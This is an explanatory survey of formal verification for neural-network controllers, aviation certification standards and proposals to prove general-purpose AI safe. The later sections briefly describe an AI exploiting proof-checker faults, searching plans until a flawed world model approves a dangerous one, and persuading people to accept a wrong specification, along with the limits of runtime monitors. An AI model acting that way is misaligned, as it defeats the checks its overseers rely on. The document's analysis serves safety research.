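In 2021, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer found a way to include the camera in the proof. They studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. They shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which still allows about 10³⁰⁸ different images. But the aircraft's safety depends mainly on two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

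The team recorded images in a flight simulator at many known positions and headings. They used the images to train a generator, a network that produces a plausible image from a position, a heading and two extra numbers that account for other differences between images. They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers and returns a steering command, so existing verifiers could handle it. The team used a cell-by-cell analysis, like the one for HCAS and VCAS, to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

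The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Its four inputs can produce only a small fraction of the possible 128-pixel images, and a real picture with a puddle, a skid mark or sensor noise will almost never match one of them exactly. The team measured how closely the generator could reproduce recorded images, but they checked only a sample, and those images came from a simulator. The generator could also be wrong about position. If its picture for "two metres left of centre" looks like one metre left, the proof uses the wrong steering command for that position. The engineer could allow every pixel of each generated image to vary slightly, but the verifier would then have to handle 128 varying inputs again.

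*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses geometry instead of a trained generator. It calculates how much each pixel can change as objects in a known scene move, then carries these limits through the controller and the vehicle's motion to find the states the vehicle can reach. The proof doesn't rely on a learned generator, but it requires a description of the scene and covers only what that description includes.

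### A drug-dosing network built for proof

Another option is to choose a task and a network for which a proof is feasible. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too high a concentration of the drug in the blood can damage the kidneys, so the concentration must never exceed a set limit, however long the treatment lasts. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs, and chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

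Calculating the possible concentrations dose by dose would not prove this, because the approximation errors grow with every step. The researchers instead looked for a property of a single dose that makes the whole treatment safe. In their model, the body absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and removes it at a rate kₑ. A dose D raises the concentration by at most mD, where

m = (1/V) × (kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ))

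and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. If c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, the property is

c + mD ≤ limit

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and the limit is 40 milligrams per litre. Then m is about 0.0155, so a patient with a concentration of 12 milligrams per litre could receive up to about 1,800 milligrams, and a patient with a concentration of 30 could receive up to about 650.

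For a given patient, m is constant, so the property is linear and suits neural network verifiers. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, checks it for every permitted combination of the five inputs. Marabou cannot prove that the property keeps the patient safe for any number of doses, so that part is proved by induction in the proof assistant Rocq. With these values, each dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, so by the next dose everything already in the blood is declining, and the new total cannot exceed c + mD. The query for Marabou and the assumption used in Rocq are both generated from a single specification written in a language called Vehicle, so the two halves of the proof use the same version of the property.

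However, the published theorem has a gap because its total concentration counts the doses but not any drug already in the blood at the start. Suppose a patient in the example above starts at 30 and receives the largest permitted dose. Twelve hours later the true concentration is about 13, but the formula gives about 4, so it permits a second dose that raises the true level to about 46. Adding what remains of the initial drug to the total fixes the argument. A controller that measured the patient's concentration would include this amount anyway.

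A more important problem is that the model describes a drug taken by mouth, while hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also treats the elimination rate kₑ as fixed, although the drug can damage the kidneys that remove it. If the kidneys removed the drug at half the assumed rate, the 1,800-milligram dose would raise the patient's drug level from 12 to about 41, just over the limit.

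Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result without a certificate to check. They trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the property.

### Proofs from a finite number of simulator runs

Some systems have a structure that lets a few simulator runs prove a property of every state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this structure to find barrier certificates. A barrier certificate consists of a threshold and a function B that assigns a number to each state. B is at or below the threshold in every starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and the system never moves from a state at or below the threshold to one above it. The states at or below the threshold therefore form an invariant.

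The method assumes that the system is monotone, meaning that raising the starting value of any variable never lowers any variable later. For example, if more cars start on or join any of a motorway's 1,000 sections, no section will have fewer cars a minute later than it would otherwise have had. The method also requires that raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves the state unsafe.

Suppose a motorway section is unsafe with more than 40 cars, and every section starts with at most 5. An engineer puts 30 cars in every section of the simulator, sets the inflow to its maximum and runs one step. If no section then has more than 30 cars, this one run proves that the motorway stays safe at every later step. Any state with at most 30 cars per section lies below the tested state, so its next state also has at most 30 per section.

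Real problems rarely fit such a simple box, so Alavi's team trains a monotone neural network as B. They divide the states into boxes and run the simulator from the highest corner of each box that might lie within the threshold, since that corner is the worst case for the box. Training succeeds when B meets all the conditions at these corners, and monotonicity extends the result to every state in between. If training fails, the system may still be safe, so the program divides the boxes further and tries again.

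| Simulated system | Variables | Simulator runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators connected like a large power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Testing every combination of just two values per variable would take 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ runs for the last system. The method needs fewer runs only because it assumes the system is monotone, which the runs cannot show. Engineers have to justify that assumption from the system's physics or design. A dosing controller may not be monotone, because a higher concentration now leads to a smaller dose and possibly a lower concentration later. Aircraft encounters break the rule about unsafe states, since climbing can take an aircraft out of danger. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, but analysing the larger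 system can raise false alarms about the original. The proof also applies only to the simulator.

### What authorities ask of learned components

Standards bodies and regulators have published guidance on learned components, but much of it is recent or unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them in aviation | Published in March 2024 |
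| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft published in June 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Developing aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI and safety in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Part on formal methods published in 2023 |
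| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | First published in 2020 |

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the older methods are not enough. For example, ordinary coverage measures provide almost no information about a neural network, because a single test can exercise all of its code. Under Issue 2, applicants must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will work, test the network on separate data, estimate its performance on new inputs, and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour.

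Proof can supply some of this evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended. But EASA said it would at first exclude learned components from levels A and B, the two most critical, and accept only networks that finish training before they enter service. It also does not allow less rigour merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

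The draft of Issue 3 covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants where the limits of the system's operating conditions lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme cases, and how the operator will detect declining performance in service.

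The FAA started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network has to meet only level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation.

ED-324 (ARP6983 to SAE International) is meant to give both authorities a common standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of the year. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. They add that the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process, with too little on evaluating the finished network.

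Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, according to Fink, Adiego and colleagues in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*. The standards describe a division of work in which a safety engineer sets the requirement, a control engineer turns it into numerical limits, and a formal methods expert writes these in a form that a verifier accepts. IEC 61511, the safety standard for chemical and other process plants, does not yet cover neural networks. UL 4600 calls for developers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough, but does not prescribe a particular method.

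### Assigning each claim to a method

A safety case, which is one kind of assurance case, starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Christensen and colleagues describe an assurance case for an ACAS Xu safety net in which the original table is the specification.

For the car with the braking monitor, the top claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane on a dry motorway.

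| Smaller claim | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A car that obeys the monitor always has room to stop | Proof | Induction on d ≥ v²/12 |
| The monitor's program applies the rule correctly | Enumeration | All 1,048,576 pairs of speed and distance |
| The detector finds every obstacle above the stated height | Proof and testing | Geometry of the laser beams, and measurements of the real scanner |
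| The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s² | Field data | Track tests, including worn brakes and tyres |
| The monitor seldom brakes without need | Simulation | Many varied journeys |
| The car drives only on dry motorways | Field data | Records from rain sensors and satellite positioning |

Dividing the claim between the network and its monitor can make very low failure rates testable. Suppose the network misses an important obstacle once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor fails to act on one in 10,000 of those misses. If the two fail independently, the car hits an obstacle once in a billion hours. To support the first figure with 99% confidence, a thousand cars could drive continuously for 19 days without a miss, and the second would take about 46,000 staged emergencies without a failure.

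As with programs that vote, the weak point is the assumption that the network and the laser scanner fail independently. If one in a hundred of the network's misses happens in fog that also blinds the scanner, the collision rate is at least one in ten million hours, a hundred times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence. To show even that higher rate by testing the whole system, the thousand cars would have to drive for more than five years without a collision.

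A proof can help here in a way that more testing cannot. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby considered a complex system backed up by a simple one that may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in service. Whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one emergency to the next. For the car, the collision rate is therefore at most the network's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, even if the same situations are hard for both. If an assessor puts the chance of any flaw in the monitor at one in 1,000, the limit is one collision in 100 million hours. But a monitor that fog can blind is not perfect if the car ever drives in fog, however good its proof is. To use the argument, the developers would have to keep the car out of fog or make it stop safely when visibility falls.

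The division also determines how much work developers must repeat after an update. The braking proof holds for any network, so it still holds after retraining, though developers would have to measure the network's miss rate again. A measured limit on perception error applies only to the network that was measured, and a proof about a generator joined to a controller applies only to that pair.

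## Could a general-purpose AI system be proved safe?

General-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, accept almost any text and attempt almost any task. Nobody has proved one safe. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, too many to check one by one, and nobody can specify safe behaviour for every task. Some researchers therefore want to require proofs about what an AI produces, so that people need not understand or trust the AI itself. Critics reply that such proofs would need a far better model of the physical world than science can supply. By late 2026, AI systems had written successful proofs about software, but proofs based on understanding how a trained model works covered only toy models.

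### Three things to prove

Suppose a company uses an AI system to design DNA for bacteria that make medicines. A checking program examines each design, and a machine called a synthesiser then makes the DNA. The company could try to prove three different claims.

| What the proof is about | Claim | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the AI | The synthesiser makes only sequences that the checking program has approved | A model of the computer |
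| Something the AI produced | This sequence cannot cause disease | A definition of "cause disease" and a model of biology |
| The AI itself | The AI never proposes a dangerous sequence, whatever anyone asks | The same definition and model, and an analysis of billions of weights |

A proof about the surrounding software holds for any AI, but it is only as useful as the checking program's rule for approving a sequence. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can write a good enough rule.

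### The case for demanding proofs from an AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlling an AI more capable than people. Even such an AI cannot prove a false statement, and a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. People could therefore require the AI to supply a proof of safety for any program or plan before they use it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to build this requirement into hardware, so that the synthesiser, for example, would not work without a valid proof.

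Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how this works on a small scale. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to supply evidence for its answer. For 212 and 159, it might answer 53 and give the equation 53 = 212 − 159 as evidence. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The checker needs no information about the transformer's weights. If the transformer makes a mistake, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

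The argument depends on a checker that the AI cannot fool by exploiting faults like those that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to actions in the physical world. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
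- a safety specification, which states the property that the AI must satisfy;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm or something comparable. For a single plan, it might take the form

P(harm, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable risk. As with a simulator, errors in the model limit what a proof can show. If the model's probabilities could be wrong by one in a thousand, a proof that the risk is below one in a billion supports only the claim that it is below about one in a thousand.

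Dalrymple and colleagues say the model of the world can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The proof about the braking monitor did this by assuming only that the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², so it did not require a theory of how tyres grip the road.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

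Proofs suit systems with complete, exact rules. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack such rules, so proofs about an AI in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Even with perfect rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for strong formal guarantees, which Dickson argues would require going far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges.

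The DNA example supports Dickson's argument. To prove that a new sequence cannot cause disease, the world model would have to describe how bacteria use it, how it might spread to other organisms and how different people's bodies would react. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a computer model of a whole bacterial cell with only 525 genes. It correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without a given gene 79% of the time. Biological models have improved since, but a person has about 20,000 genes and trillions of cells, and a claim about disease would have to hold for everyone.

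*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, concludes that a learned world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can all lead to unsafe decisions. Such errors become more dangerous when an AI searches for plans the model will accept. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every 10,000 dangerous plans. A person who submits a single dangerous plan will almost certainly be refused, but an AI that tries a million of them will find about 100 that pass.

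### Designing systems so that proof is possible

In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro agrees that the transition to provably safe technology would be very difficult and might involve great hardship. But he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI with the mathematical ability to help. His main point is that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists.

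For DNA, that could mean accepting only sequences assembled from well-studied parts according to fixed rules. A program can check exactly whether a sequence follows the rules, and a regulator or the synthesiser's owner could repeat the check without trusting the company or its AI. Experiments would still have to show that sequences following the rules are harmless. The rules would also exclude many of the new designs that are the main reason to use an AI.

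Looser rules leave gaps, as DNA screening shows. Companies that make DNA to order already screen orders against lists of dangerous genes. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that they had used AI to redesign known harmful proteins, only on a computer, and that screening programs missed many of the designs. Updated versions of the programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Proving that a program applied its list correctly would not have closed this gap, because the list did not cover the missed designs.

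Dickson is therefore right that nobody can now prove an arbitrary sequence harmless. Omohundro's approach can still produce useful proofs that a design follows tested rules, but these guarantee less than most people would understand by "provably safe".

Some objections are mathematical. Omohundro notes that people often raise the halting problem, but it does not prevent proofs about particular programs. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof about AI systems that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presented the new proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Developers can do that and also use proofs, as they do when they combine a proof with a runtime monitor.

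### Proofs about generated code

Dickson's objection is much weaker for software, because engineers build computers to follow exact rules. Dickson also doubted that AI would greatly improve formal models of the physical world in time to help with AI threats. AI has since transformed proof for software, as Anthropic's work on 123 libraries shows, but those proofs needed no model of anything outside the computer.

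Suppose the company's AI writes the program that passes approved designs to the synthesiser. The property "send a sequence only if its approval code is valid" is short and exact, and another AI could write the proof. Even if proved correct, the program could send a dangerous sequence that the checking program had wrongly approved, because a proof does not connect the specification to the world, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out.

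AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to cover. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal methods for agents' plans. Usually, a language model translates a user's request into a formal specification, and the plan is then checked against it. Like AI-written specifications of programs, these translations usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

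Runtime monitoring, which checks each action before the agent takes it, is the only approach in the review that developers have used in real products. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, monitors blocked most individual unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. For example, an agent might cancel a traveller's flight, which the rules permit, and then find that the monitor blocks the payment for a new one. The traveller is stranded even though the monitor made the correct decision at each step. A proof about the whole plan could rule this out, but only if someone had specified that the traveller must never end up without a flight.

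### Proofs about a trained model

Some researchers have tried to prove facts about the model itself. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding how a network works could shorten a proof about it, as the invariant shortened the proof about the train doors.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. In the main example, the transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so it has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running it on all of them shows that it is right about 99.9% of the time. The paper also explains the transformer's method, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention to the output.

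This explanation leads to a shorter proof. The transformer is most likely to fail when smaller numbers draw attention away from the largest one. The worst case provably occurs when an input contains at most three different values: the largest number, the last number in the list and one other. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three values, about 64³ = 262,144 of them, instead of every list of four. It guarantees an accuracy of about 98%. Even shorter proofs, which don't check every combination of three, guaranteed at most about 83%.

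The team tested 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave stronger guarantees. The team therefore suggests using the length and strength of a proof to measure how well someone understands a network.

The main obstacle was "structureless noise", the small and apparently random differences that remain after an explanation accounts for the main pattern in a set of weights. In practice these differences mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the same direction. If 1,000 differences of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3 but could be as large as 10. Without further information, a proof must use the larger figure, which is about 30 times too high. After two such steps, the limit can be 1,000 times too high,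 and large language models have dozens of layers.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks, their proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times as fast as trying every input. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU layer of a transformer that adds numbers on a clock face. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each ReLU contributing one rectangle.

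All these tasks have an exact correct answer for every input, and all the networks are small enough to verify by enumeration instead. The proofs show that understanding a network can replace some of the enumeration, which would matter for models too large to enumerate. They do not show how to specify correct behavior for a chatbot. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition classified pictures, but they were also tiny.

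For large models, researchers have turned to statistical guarantees. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying properties such as how securely a model writes code. In a 2025 paper on dangerous conversations, Chengxiao Wang and colleagues treat a conversation as a random path through a network of related questions. They sample many paths and calculate confidence limits on the probability that the model gives a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, they showed a probability as high as 70% for one way of choosing the questions. This is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, but a low probability would be weaker evidence of safety because an attacker does not choose questions at random.

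### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed around these ideas. Under the original plan from early 2024, an AI would propose, for example, a method for controlling a power grid, and a "gatekeeper" would allow the method to be used only with a mathematical safety guarantee. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

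In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and that Dalrymple now thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for this work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs instead. ARIA later also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, which was meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this round was based partly on the idea that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false.

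Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

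HACMS, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this choice. Engineers in the programme installed seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

Several of the new efforts concern the software around an AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build and verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Customers often share a processor, and a fault could expose one customer's text to another or stop the service. A proof could rule out such faults, but it would not show that the model's advice is safe. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that protect AI models from theft with one-way data links and verified communication protocols.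 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and notes that it can secure many vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk.

ARIA's change of course is only weak evidence against the original proposal. ARIA changed its plans because AI advanced quickly and political agreement looked unlikely, not because a gatekeeper had failed in a trial. But the change leaves the hardest part of the proposal, a guarantee about an AI that acts in the physical world, largely untested. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and transport as later goals.

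The new plan also depends on AI behaving well. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. ARIA wants AI to help people write and examine these too. A proof checker can reject a false proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it cannot detect that the AI has persuaded someone to accept the wrong specification. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
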